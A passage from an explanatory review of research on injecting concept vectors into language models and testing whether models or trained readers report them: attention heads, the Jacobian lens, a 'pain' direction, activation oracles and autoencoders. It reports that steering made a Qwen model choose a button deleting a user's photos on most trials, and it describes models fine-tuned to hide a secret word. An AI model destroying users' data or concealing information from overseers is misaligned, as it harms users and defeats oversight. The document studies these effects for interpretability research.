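The researchers ran each prompt with and without an injection, then copied the outputs of selected heads from one run into the other at the last token of the prompt. An optimisation procedure chose 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3 to 4 percent of all heads, that together had a large effect on whether the model reported a position. Copying their outputs from an injection run into a clean run made the model report positions more often, and copying in the other direction made it answer "none" more often. The procedure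 selected the heads for having this effect, so the evidence is that the effect persisted with new concepts and new words.

In a later layer of each model, one or two router heads mattered most for naming the right position. During an injection, these heads attended more to the token just after the altered word. When Zou and colleagues redirected that attention to the token after a different word, the model's most common answer became that word's position, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

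They also tested the gate heads and router heads together. They started from a clean run and substituted in the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The table shows the percentage of the time the model named each position.

| Model | Position from the router heads | Position from the gate heads | Each other position |
|---|---|---|---|
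| Qwen3-4B | 38.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The remaining answers, between about a quarter and a half, were "none". When the model named a position, its answer mostly followed the router heads. But supplying router outputs from an injection did not fully restore reports when the gate heads had their clean outputs. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does not translate the injection directly into an answer, because it still often answered "none" even though location information was present.

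The answers clearly depend on internal information about where the injection was, but it is harder to say whether the model represents that information as a fact about itself. A router head might attend to whichever word stands out and pass on its label, without any information about which concept made it stand out.

The injections were also very strong, at three to six times the length of the activation itself, and came at or near the first layer. In the vision-language study, by contrast, Gemma-3-27B detected concepts best at a dose of 0.2, about 60 percent of the way through the model. Random vectors of the same length as the strong injections did not increase position reports, so size alone can't explain the result. But the same heads may not handle weaker or later injections.

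Even at a fixed dose, models located some concepts much more reliably than others. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position. Zou and colleagues found that the largest component of the change in the keys was only 8 to 22 percent bigger for easily located concepts than for difficult ones, while the gate heads' queries picked up that component 20 to 80 percent more strongly.

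The two studies disagree less than it seems about whether attention matters. In Gemma-3-27B, the vector was present at the position where the answer began, so later MLPs could respond to it there. In the location task, information had to travel from one of ten words to the end of the prompt, and only attention can move information between positions. Zou and colleagues did not study how MLPs process the information once it reaches the end of the prompt.

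### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, to investigate which part of a concept vector lets the model name the concept. Neither circuit study explains this.

The lens builds on the fact that a later score $w$ is most sensitive to the direction $J^\top w$ at an earlier site. It uses the model's output for a particular word as the score and averages the Jacobian $J$ over many texts:

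$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the end of the network at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages. Because it includes later positions, it also captures words that the model might say further on. The readout is then

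$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final activation into a logit for every token, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. If $w$ is the row of $W_U$ for "ocean", then $J_\ell^\top w$ is the lens vector for "ocean" at layer $\ell$. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the older logit lens.

The averaging is meant to separate an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effects in one context. For example, when the question is how many legs a spider has, the activation for "spider" helps produce "8". Such effects should mostly average out over a thousand unrelated passages.

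#### Swapping one thought for another

In the first experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer", and the model said soccer. They then exchanged the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" in the activations at every token position:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

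The columns of $V$ are the two lens vectors, $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, $c$ lists how much of each vector the activation contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. Suppose the lens vectors are perpendicular and have length one, and the activation contains 3 of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby". The swap changes these amounts to 0.5 and 3, and leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. In the experiment, the swap changed the model's answer to "rugby".

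A swap is an injection that takes its strength from the model's own activations, so the new concept is about as strong as the one it replaces. This makes the choice of strength much less arbitrary. Across 14 categories, with target words that were not among the model's ten most likely answers, swaps reliably moved the target towards the top of the model's ranked answers.

#### Injecting a word while the model reads the question

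In the researchers' partial repeat of Lindsey's experiment, Claude's default answer was "elephant". The lens showed that word at the comma after "If so", while the model was still reading the question. This suggested that the model might take its answer partly from what it had represented while reading.

In support of this, the model could name words whose lens vectors the researchers injected during the user's turn. When they injected "lightning", the word became likely only at the point where the answer names the thought. A constant push towards saying "lightning" might have affected the whole answer. However, a noun like "lightning" would rarely fit earlier in the sentence, so even a constant push might be hard to see there.

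For 100 concepts, the researchers varied the injection strength and plotted the median reciprocal rank of the injected word against it. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the word is the most likely next word, 0.5 if it is second and 0.1 if it is tenth. It changes little until the word is near the top. Climbing from 1,000th place to 20th adds only 0.049, while moving from second to first adds 0.5. A sudden rise in the curve would therefore not show that the underlying representation has a threshold.

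### The part of a concept vector that reaches the report

These tests inject directions that the researchers built to affect words, but most injection experiments use ordinary concept vectors. The researchers therefore made some ordinary vectors with Lindsey's "Tell me about" recipe and split each into a lens component and a remainder. The lens component was the best positively weighted combination of 16 lens vectors they could find.

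The lens component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance. Variance scales with the square of length, so this component was about a quarter as long as the whole vector ($\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$). The researchers rescaled both parts of the vector to the same length and repeated the swap experiment with each.

| Directions used for the swap | Target among the model's top five answers |
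|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two words | 88% |
| Lens components of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of the concept vectors | 5% |

The injection experiment gave a similar result. The lens component produced correct reports nearly as often as a pure lens vector did, while the remainder rarely produced them, even at several times the strength.

The table compares the effects of the two parts at equal length. In the original vector, the remainder is about four times as long as the lens component, so the table doesn't show how much each part contributed to the original effect. It does suggest that a report can fail simply because the injected vector has a small lens component. Even if the vector represents "ocean" well, the model would then have little to report from. Injecting the vector more strongly would mostly add more of the remainder, which doesn't help.

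#### Clamping

The remainder might still influence the report indirectly if later layers derive the concept from it and write the concept into the lens directions. To test this, the researchers repeated the remainder experiments while clamping the concept's lens coordinates, resetting them at every layer and position to their values from an untouched run. If the remainder affects the report only through those coordinates, its effect should disappear.

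With the lens coordinates clamped, the remainder's effect on the report fell from 5 percent to zero in the swap experiment and almost to zero in the injection experiment. In causal terms, the lens coordinates mediate that effect. Clamping at every layer makes this test more informative than ordinary removal of a direction, after which later layers can restore the missing concept.

### How much of the link is built in

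The lens vector for "rugby" is defined as the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "rugby". When the researchers swap it in and the model says "rugby", the result partly confirms that they calculated the lens correctly. They acknowledge that the method guarantees some relationship between lens and report. The clamping result has the same weakness. Clamping holds fixed the directions with the strongest average effect on the relevant words, so it was always likely to reduce the chance that the model says them.

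Tests in which the correct answer differs from the injected word are harder to explain this way. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

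The model seems to use the animal to work out the number, because swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17 percent of the network's depth. This is evidence against the other possible explanation, that the lens vector for "ant" already contained a component for "6".

The researchers also used 90 questions to test split concept vectors for these hidden intermediate steps. The lens component changed the answer on 61 percent of trials, about the same as pure lens vectors. The remainder changed it on 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers clamped the concept's lens coordinates. The remainder had a larger effect on reasoning than on direct reports, but most of that effect also passed through the lens directions.

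Swaps work better for some concepts than for others. The researchers exchanged pairs of countries, months, animals and number words on prompts that asked for related facts, such as a country's capital or language. The answer changed to match on 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, perhaps because the model represents that concept in a direction that no single token's lens vector captures.

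A swap can also change the report without changing other uses of the same information. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the name of the language for another. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model called the passage French and gave the franc as the country's currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The lens showed "Spanish" in all these tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it. An injection test based on the model's report could therefore validate a direction that the model doesn't use when it continues the text.

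The lens is itself a concept readout. To test it, the researchers injected a contrastive direction between prompts framed as tests and prompts framed as ordinary conversation, rather than a lens vector. They measured the average lens score for "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. In Claude Opus 4.6, this score rose steadily as the steering strength went from −0.1 to 0 to +0.1, on all six sets of prompts. They took the scores from the steered model's responses, so part of the rise may reflect what the model wrote.

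### Outside commentary

Anthropic invited responses to the paper and collected them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one of them, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues disagree with parts of the paper's interpretation. The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of human consciousness, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

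In one of the responses, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long find strong evidence that the model can report some representations and reason with them in ways it can't with others. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. A method that searches for directions with large effects on words should find such directions even if they work through unrelated mechanisms. They also point out that the model's real concepts may not match its vocabulary. "Dog" and "DOG" can have separate lens vectors, while a concept such as "sheepdog" may have none.

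Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which makes those findings less likely to be specific to Claude. The researchers have published their code and lenses for open models.

Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, proposed a dose-response test. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends to produce either a full response or almost none. They suggested giving a model stimuli of increasing strength and checking whether the lens directions switch on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually.

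In a related experiment, the Anthropic researchers fed the model blends of two concepts. In early layers, the activations reflected the blend. By about halfway through the network, most trials with an evenly balanced blend had settled on one concept or the other, most clearly in the lens component. Averaging these trials would give a response near one half, although hardly any single trial responded that way. Plotting only the average response at each dose could therefore make a switch look like a gradual rise, so experimenters also need to plot the spread of individual trials.

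## Injected states that change behaviour but go unreported

When an experimenter injects a concept and the readout doesn't respond, the readout may be insensitive. Alternatively, the vector may have had no effect on the model, or its effect may have faded before it reached the readout. The question may have left the model no good way to answer, or the anchor may be wrong, so that the expected answer was incorrect. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, checked most of these explanations in one study, using a direction other researchers had published under the label "pain".

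### The pain direction

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, built the direction from 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories described pain in a broad sense: physical injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure. The other five were controls, including fear, anger and painless bodily sensations. Every sentence ended with "I feel:", and they recorded the activation at the colon. They subtracted the average control activation from the average pain activation, then projected out the main directions along which the control sentences varied, since these were unlikely to be specific to pain.

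The method worked in all 25 open models tested, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. The direction separated pain from the controls on held-out natural-language sentences with an area under the curve of at least 0.91.

Steering along it also changed what models did. In one test, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B chose between a button that would delete the user's poems and photos of their children and a button that would turn on a desk lamp. Steering raised the share of trials in which it chose deletion from 0 to 83 percent. An auditor would want to know about a state with this effect, so whether the model reports it is worth testing.

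### Ferrara's experiment and its controls

Ferrara tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Because chat models' training often makes them deny having feelings, Ferrara also ran both Qwen models with adapters that Tagliabue and colleagues had released to remove this denial. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original weights.

Ferrara gave each model 120 neutral tasks and added a vector at every token of the task and the model's answer, at doses of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5 times the typical activation length. The 0.6 dose is close to the one Tagliabue and colleagues used. In a new turn, Ferrara asked the model whether anything had changed and had it choose one of five descriptions: pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotional content, or nothing. The question had three wordings, one of which was simply how the model felt.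 Ferrara also injected vectors for sadness and fear.

Sham trials measured the false alarm rate, which was below 1 percent in the unmodified 7B and 8B models. The other controls dealt with less obvious problems.

#### Random vectors matched on disruption

Most earlier studies compared the concept vector with random vectors of the same length. But vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others. A model that detected only the disturbance could then seem to identify the concept.

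Ferrara matched the disturbance instead. At each point in an answer, the steered model assigns probabilities $p$ to the possible next tokens, and the unsteered model assigns probabilities $q$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different they are:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Ferrara averaged it over the answers to 16 tasks and rescaled three random vectors until each was within 3 percent of the pain vector's average. In the smaller models, the rescaled vectors were 0.94 to 1.31 times as long as the pain vector, so matching on length would have been slightly off. The sadness and fear vectors matched the pain vector only in length.

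#### The text-only condition

If steering fills the model's answer with self-criticism, the model could infer a negative state from those words alone. Ferrara therefore reran the same transcript, including the altered answer, without the vector. The words are the same in both runs, so any difference between the two reports must come from the injected state.

### What the models reported

Combining the three smaller configurations (Llama, and Qwen2.5-7B with and without its adapter) with three wordings, four doses and three emotions gives 108 conditions, each with 120 pairs of reports. Two conditions each had one pair in which the model named the right emotion with the vector present but not from the text alone, and the other 106 had none.

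Zero successes in 120 trials don't prove that the true rate is zero. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5 percent of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^{120} = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 0.025$. The injected state therefore added at most about 2.5 percentage points in each of those conditions.

Llama named pain in only one of its 36 conditions, at the highest dose and under one wording. It did so on 4 of 120 trials, but also on 3 from the text alone. In the same condition, it signalled a change on 8 trials where it had not done so from the text alone. This might be weak detection without naming, but with 108 comparisons it could also be chance.

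Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain vector, half of them with the adapter. In all 17,640 of its reports without the adapter, it said that nothing had changed, so those reports carry no information about any state. Removing the trained denial did not solve the problem, because it could replace one default answer with another. With its adapter, Qwen2.5-7B reported a pattern with no emotional character on 90 to 96 percent of trials under one wording, including sham trials.

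### Keeping the steering on during the question

In the main experiment, the vector was present in the earlier text but not in the question or the report. Because a model might report its state more readily while the steering is still on, Ferrara then kept the vector on throughout and added two comparisons. In one, the steered model judged the emotional tone of a neutral passage that the prompt attributed to someone else. In the other, an unsteered model read the steered model's answer and judged its tone.

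At a dose of 0.6, the models still rarely named pain. Qwen2.5-7B with its adapter did so on 1.9 percent of trials, and the other four configurations never did. The table gives each model's percentage at a dose of 1.5.

| Model | Steered model, about itself | Steered model, about a neutral passage | Unsteered model, about the steered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 38.3 | 24.2 |
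| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with adapter | 2.2 | 0.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with adapter | 3.9 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

Llama's 37.8 percent is weak evidence of introspection because Llama described a neutral passage as expressing pain just as often, as the second column shows. The vector was probably affecting whatever Llama wrote. The higher dose is also less informative because 65 to 100 percent of the self-reports had no usable category, and another model had to label them.

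The last column shows a weakness in the text-only condition. An unsteered reader could often recognise the emotion in the steered answers, yet in the main experiment at this dose, text-only reports named pain on only 5 of 1,800 trials. The models evidently didn't use clues in the text when asked about themselves. This somewhat strengthens the negative result, because even a small contribution from the injected state would have stood out against such a low baseline.

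With sadness and fear, by contrast, the steered model in 6 of 20 comparisons named the injected emotion more often when describing itself than when describing the passage, and in 2 it did so less often. The clearest case was fear in Qwen2.5-7B, which the model named 37.2 percent of the time when describing itself and 7.5 percent when describing the passage.

*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes a vector computed from rewarded and punished runs through a maze. Steering towards punishment also made models report negative states. Llama's result shows why such reports should be compared with the same model's judgements about something else.

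### The effect on choices

A vector that did nothing would also produce no reports. To rule this out, Ferrara repeated the button task. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the user's photos, in percent.

| Alternative button | Adapter | Sham | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on a desk lamp | No | 0.0 | 80.2 | 29.2 | 3.2 | 22.5 |
| Turns on a desk lamp | Yes | 0.0 | 83.4 | 15.8 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
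| Does nothing | No | 0.0 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 2.0 | 18.8 |
| Does nothing | Yes | 0.2 | 73.3 | 62.1 | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The pain vector clearly affected the model's later computation. Whether its effect was specific to pain depended on the alternative. Pain produced far more deletions than sadness when the alternative was the lamp, but the gap was small or absent when the alternative was a button that did nothing.

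Ferrara also asked for a report after each choice in a version where the harmful button promised to relieve the model's pain. Without its adapter, Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of the 1,212 trials with the pain vector, including 373 in which it had just chosen a harmful button. After harmful choices, Qwen2.5-7B named pain 15.2 percent of the time from the transcript text alone and 5.8 percent of the time with the vector added back.

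These choices do not show that a model in this state wants to cause harm or escape pain. Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered 32B model which button would be better to press, and separately which would be worse. On 52 percent of prompts, it gave the harmful button as the answer to both. When pressing a relief button had no downside, steering reduced how often the model chose it from 86 to 56 percent. They conclude that the vector disrupts the model's avoidance of harm.

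The 32B model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with the vector and 137 without it, so the disruption is not a general loss of ability. But the order of the options had a strong effect. In Ferrara's test of the same model without its adapter, the model with the pain vector chose a relief button, which deleted the photos, on 92 percent of trials when the prompt described that button first and on 16 percent when it came second.

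### Whether the information reached the report

Even if a vector changes behaviour, its effect may not reach the position where the model forms its report. In Ferrara's main experiment, it did. Ferrara trained linear probes on the activation at the last token before the report, and they distinguished pain from sadness with a balanced accuracy of 98 to 100 percent, compared with 58 to 77 percent when the model processed the same transcripts without the vector. Nothing had been added at that position, so the vector's effect could only have arrived through attention.

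A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Ferrara also looked for smaller effects on the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, injecting joy, calm, the ocean or music tended to raise the probability of the matching answer more than that of the others. Injecting pain or sadness never had this effect. In the main setup, it also didn't shift choices towards the injected state when the model had to pick between two states and couldn't answer "nothing". When Ferrara injected the states at an early layer instead, choices shifted towards sadness, joy and the ocean, but still not towards pain. An unsuitable question or a habit of answering "nothing" therefore can't fully explain the missing reports.

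#### A trained reporter as a positive control

A positive control checks that a test can detect an effect by using a case where the result should be positive. Ferrara made one by training a new adapter to report the injected state. The training transcripts always contained the model's unsteered answer, so their text was the same whichever vector Ferrara had injected, and the adapter could learn the right label only from the activations.

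With new adapters trained on 80 tasks, the 7B and 8B models named the correct condition on every trial of the 40 remaining tasks, even with a question wording not used in training. Without these adapters, the same models never named pain, sadness or fear on those transcripts. The information needed for a correct report was therefore present, and the procedure could register one.

The adapter changed the attention weights, so training may have created a route from the state to the report that the untrained models lacked. The single constant vector that raised detection in Gemma-3-27B is better evidence that a route already existed, because one vector has much less capacity than an adapter to create a new mechanism.

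*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) had earlier found the same pattern, information that was available but not reported, in eight models from seven families. When asked whether their computation had been altered, the models distinguished real interventions from shams with a pooled area under the curve of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A trained model passed the same test almost perfectly. The study matched random vectors on disruption in only one model. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception to the missing reports. It always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence separated interventions from shams with an area under the curve of 0.647, so a readout can seem to report nothing because the experimenter is scoring the wrong part of the answer.

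### Training models to report injections

Other researchers have trained models to report injections as a goal in itself. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) added each concept vector to DeepSeek-7B only at the last token before the answer. The target response in training was "I detect an injected thought about", followed by the concept, or a denial when there was no injection.

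Before training, the model correctly detected and named the concept on 0.4 percent of trials. Training on 40 concepts raised this to 70 percent, averaged over four doses. On 20 concepts not used in training, success was 85 percent at the lowest dose and 55 percent at the highest. False alarms fell from 4 to 0 in 60 sham trials.

The model claimed a detection on 95 percent of injection trials at every dose, so the decline came entirely from naming the concept correctly less often. The model may have learned to start the trained sentence whenever its activations were unusual, and the injected vector then pushed it towards the right word. Success on new concepts doesn't rule this out, because new vectors would push it towards their own words too.

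*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trained Llama models to identify which of ten sentences had been altered, a task Hahami and colleagues had used. A push towards a concept word wouldn't help a model identify the sentence. The paper tested the models on 50 held-out concepts and averaged accuracy over layers and injection strengths.

| Model | Before training | After training | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
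| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 10% |

Accuracy depended heavily on the injections used in training. In the smallest model, training with random noise instead of concept vectors gave only 14.9 percent accuracy, and training with concepts always injected at the same layer gave 28.2 percent.

The researchers also tested whether the skill transferred to judging which of two injections was stronger. In the smallest model, average accuracy rose from 30.2 to 52.2 percent in the best training condition. Guessing would give 50 percent, though the researchers describe the result as successful transfer. Accuracy reached 100 percent at the best combination of layer and strengths, so the skill probably transferred to some extent, but only in part of the tested range.

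#### Transfer to new concepts

Ferrara's test of transfer was much less successful. The new adapters learned to report pain, fear, joy, the ocean, bread and one random vector. Ferrara then injected sadness, anger, calm, music and another random vector. The labels for these five were among the possible answers during training but had never been correct. With the wording used in training, Llama never gave the correct label, and Qwen2.5-7B gave it on at most 6 percent of trials for each of the five. Both models often gave the label of a similar direction. When sadness was injected, Qwen answered "pain" on every trial and Llama on 80 percent.

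Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Fonseca Rivera trained on 40 concepts and let the model answer with any word, while Ferrara trained on six and used adapters that had learned to choose among a few labels. Ferrara also cites later work by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, which found that the skill transferred only to concepts whose directions were close to those used in training. A model trained to report injected concepts may therefore perform perfectly on vectors from its training but confidently misname a new one.

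### Is the direction really pain?

If the vector labelled "pain" doesn't represent pain, a model that fails to say "pain" may not have made a mistake. The probes and trained adapters can't show whether the label is right, because an adapter could be trained just as easily to label the "bread" vector "pain". Perfect accuracy shows only that the vectors are distinguishable. The label matters less for the question of whether anything had changed, since the vectors altered most of the models' answers.

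Steered text gives little support for labelling the vector "pain" in the ordinary sense. Ferrara steered Llama on ten neutral prompts with pain, sadness, fear and random vectors. None of the 160 completions contained a word for physical pain, such as "hurt" or "ache". At a dose of 0.9, all ten completions with the pain vector contained negative self-judgements such as "guilty" or "stupid", though six of them were lists of options the model had written itself. Tagliabue and colleagues similarly found that, across their models, steering mostly produced statements of worthlessness and failure, with almost no bodily language.

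They argue that this is compatible with their definition, which includes grief, humiliation and failure, and that a system without a body may have little use for a representation of bodily pain. Their case that the direction is more specific than general unpleasantness rests on several tests:

- Sentences that described an injury but stated that the person felt no pain scored lower than pain sentences in every model, though higher than the other controls.
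- First-person pain sentences scored higher than third-person ones.
- In 420 short conversations, insults and other hostility towards the model scored 0.43 standard deviations above average, while users' descriptions of their own suffering scored 0.60 below. Fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern.
- Directions built from word statistics could separate pain sentences from controls, but did not reproduce the large gap between hostility towards the model and the user's suffering.

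Some of their other results fit the label less well. Conversations about the user's physical pain, such as a broken arm, scored lowest of all 21 categories. How distinct the direction is from other negative states also depends on how the researchers constructed it. Its cosine with negative emotion was only 0.21 when they subtracted controls that included negative emotion, but 0.77 when they built both directions against neutral sentences.

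Critics have argued that the direction only indicates that a text is about pain, regardless of who feels it. According to Ferrara, this claim is the basis for "Analgesia", a modified version of Qwen3.5-4B whose developer removed the direction from the model's weights. The developer reported that the directions for first-person and third-person pain are nearly the same, and that insults aimed at the model do not activate the pain direction.

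Ferrara checked both claims in the three models from the main experiment. The first-person and third-person directions had cosines of 0.63 to 0.73, so they overlapped substantially. But first-person pain moved the score about twice as far as third-person pain, which a signal that tracked only the topic would not explain. Insults aimed at the model did affect the score. In some early and middle layers, they scored higher than the same insults aimed at a coworker or at the user, but in most later layers they scored lower.

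The direction may not represent the model's own state, even where it distinguishes one person's pain from another's. Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles in their conversations, so that the assistant delivered the insults, and measured the activation just before the user's reply. The gap between being insulted and hearing about someone else's suffering was 1.07 standard deviations before the swap and 0.98 after it. The direction may therefore track the situation of whoever speaks next.

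## Testing trained readers of activations with known vectors

With Ferrara's adapters, a model learned to report its own state. Researchers can also train a separate model, the reader, to turn activations from the model under study, the subject model, into text. But the reader is a language model too, and it can write a fluent description that the activation doesn't support, so it also needs to be tested.

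### How activation oracles work

Karvonen and colleagues built their activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, from copies of the subject model with a small adapter. If $r$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder token in its prompt and $h$ is the subject's activation, the program replaces $r$ with

$$r' = r + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

This is an injection at a dose of 1, and the oracle's answer is whatever the model writes under that steering.

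The training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a chat model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations. The researchers knew the answers because they had the source text. An oracle can therefore work out the surrounding text from the activation and answer as anyone with the transcript could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this problem text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. One of the eleven tests in their AObench set uses identical tokens with different earlier context. An oracle that recovers only those tokens would give the same answer both times.

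### How natural language autoencoders work

In a natural language autoencoder, the part that writes the description $z$ is the verbaliser. It receives the activation in place of one token's usual input vector. The part that rebuilds the activation, the reconstructor, is a copy of only the subject's early layers, up to the layer the activation came from, with a learned linear map at the end. Training minimises the squared distance between $h$ and the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

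$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the subject model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5, which had no access to the activations, read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both parts on these guesses gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

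### Testing the reader or the whole chain

An experimenter can use a known vector to test a reader in two ways. In a reader-only test, the experimenter gives the vector directly to the reader and compares the output with the vector's label. In a whole-chain test, the experimenter injects the vector into the subject model and gives the reader an activation from later in the subject's computation.

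A reader that passes a reader-only test may still fail to recognise the concept after the subject model has processed it. When a whole-chain test fails, the subject may have lost the concept or the reader may have missed it. Using both tests on the same concepts helps separate these explanations.

The dose also works differently in the two tests. Both kinds of reader rescale their input to a standard length, so a vector $v$ and the vector $10v$ look identical to them. A reader-only test with a pure concept vector therefore has no dose to vary. In a whole-chain test, the reader receives only the direction of $h + \alpha v$. If $h$ and $v$ are perpendicular and have length one, the cosine between this mixture and the concept is

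$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

which is 0.29 at a dose of 0.3, 0.71 at a dose of 1 and 0.95 at a dose of 3. Even a perfect reader's response should therefore level off at high doses.

### Readers trained on labelled vectors

The simplest trained reader leaves the language model unchanged and trains only an adapter for its input. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, in *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, trained adapters on pairs of vectors and labels. One version multiplies every vector by the same number $s$ and adds the same vector $b$:

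$$v' = sv + b$$

This adapter has only 4,097 trainable numbers for 4,096-dimensional activations. Trained adapters ranked the right topic first 94 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for untrained baselines. The vector $b$ alone accounted for 85 percent of the improvement. This vector is the same for every input, like the constant vector that raised detection in Gemma-3-27B, so the frozen model must already have been able to use most of what the input vector contained.

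Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained the later layers of the reader itself. Their vectors were directions from sparse autoencoders, and the labels came from a public database in which a language model had summarised the texts that activated each direction most strongly. On directions not used in training, the best reader, based on Gemma-3-27B, agreed with the database label 52 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the test set, compared with 1 to 3 percent for the untrained model. With 24,000 training pairs, agreement on a general sample of directions was 51 percent at layer 16 but 27 percent at layer 53. The drop may be because fewer layers remain after layer 53 to turn a vector into words, but the directions also differed between layers.

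A reader can be correct even when it disagrees with the label. For one direction, the database label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the reader's output was "forever". The word that activated the direction most strongly was always "forever", so the reader's answer was arguably better than the label. Pepper and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. Their reader's labels scored 71 percent on a measure of label quality, compared with 63 percent for the labels used to train it.

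Meng and colleagues also varied the size of the injected vector relative to the reader's own activations, training a new reader for each strength. Agreement on the general sample was 19 percent at a strength of 0.01, 51 percent at 0.1 and 53 percent at 1. The results therefore show how strong the input must be for a reader to learn the task, not how one reader responds as a concept gets stronger.

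Other tests used vectors with no label of their own. Injecting the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together produced "love of coffee". Reversing the direction for "lessons learned" produced "lesson plan", which is related but not an opposite. This supports Lindsey's doubt about what the negative of a concept vector represents.

#### Vectors made by arithmetic

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested released autoencoders for four models on word analogies. For example, adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" should give a vector that means "queen". When the activations were taken at the words themselves, 80 to 87 percent of the autoencoders' descriptions named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted one.

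One of the added words might have suggested the answer by itself. To check this, the researchers looked at analogies where descriptions of the third word alone ("woman" in the example) never mentioned the expected word. In these cases, 77 to 82 percent of descriptions of the combined vector still mentioned it.

The output therefore depends on the whole combination, including the sign of each term. But the verbaliser is a language model and may be able to solve analogies, so it could infer "queen" from the three terms even if the combined vector is not close to the subject's own representation of "queen". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the general worry that a verbaliser might make inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes.

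### Secret words

Most tests of activation oracles have known answers but no known vector. In the Taboo task, researchers fine-tune a subject model to hint at a secret word without ever writing it, then ask the oracle for the word. The answer is exact, and its absence from the text makes text inversion a less likely explanation for a correct guess. But the concept got into the model through training, so nobody knows which vector represents it or how strong it is.

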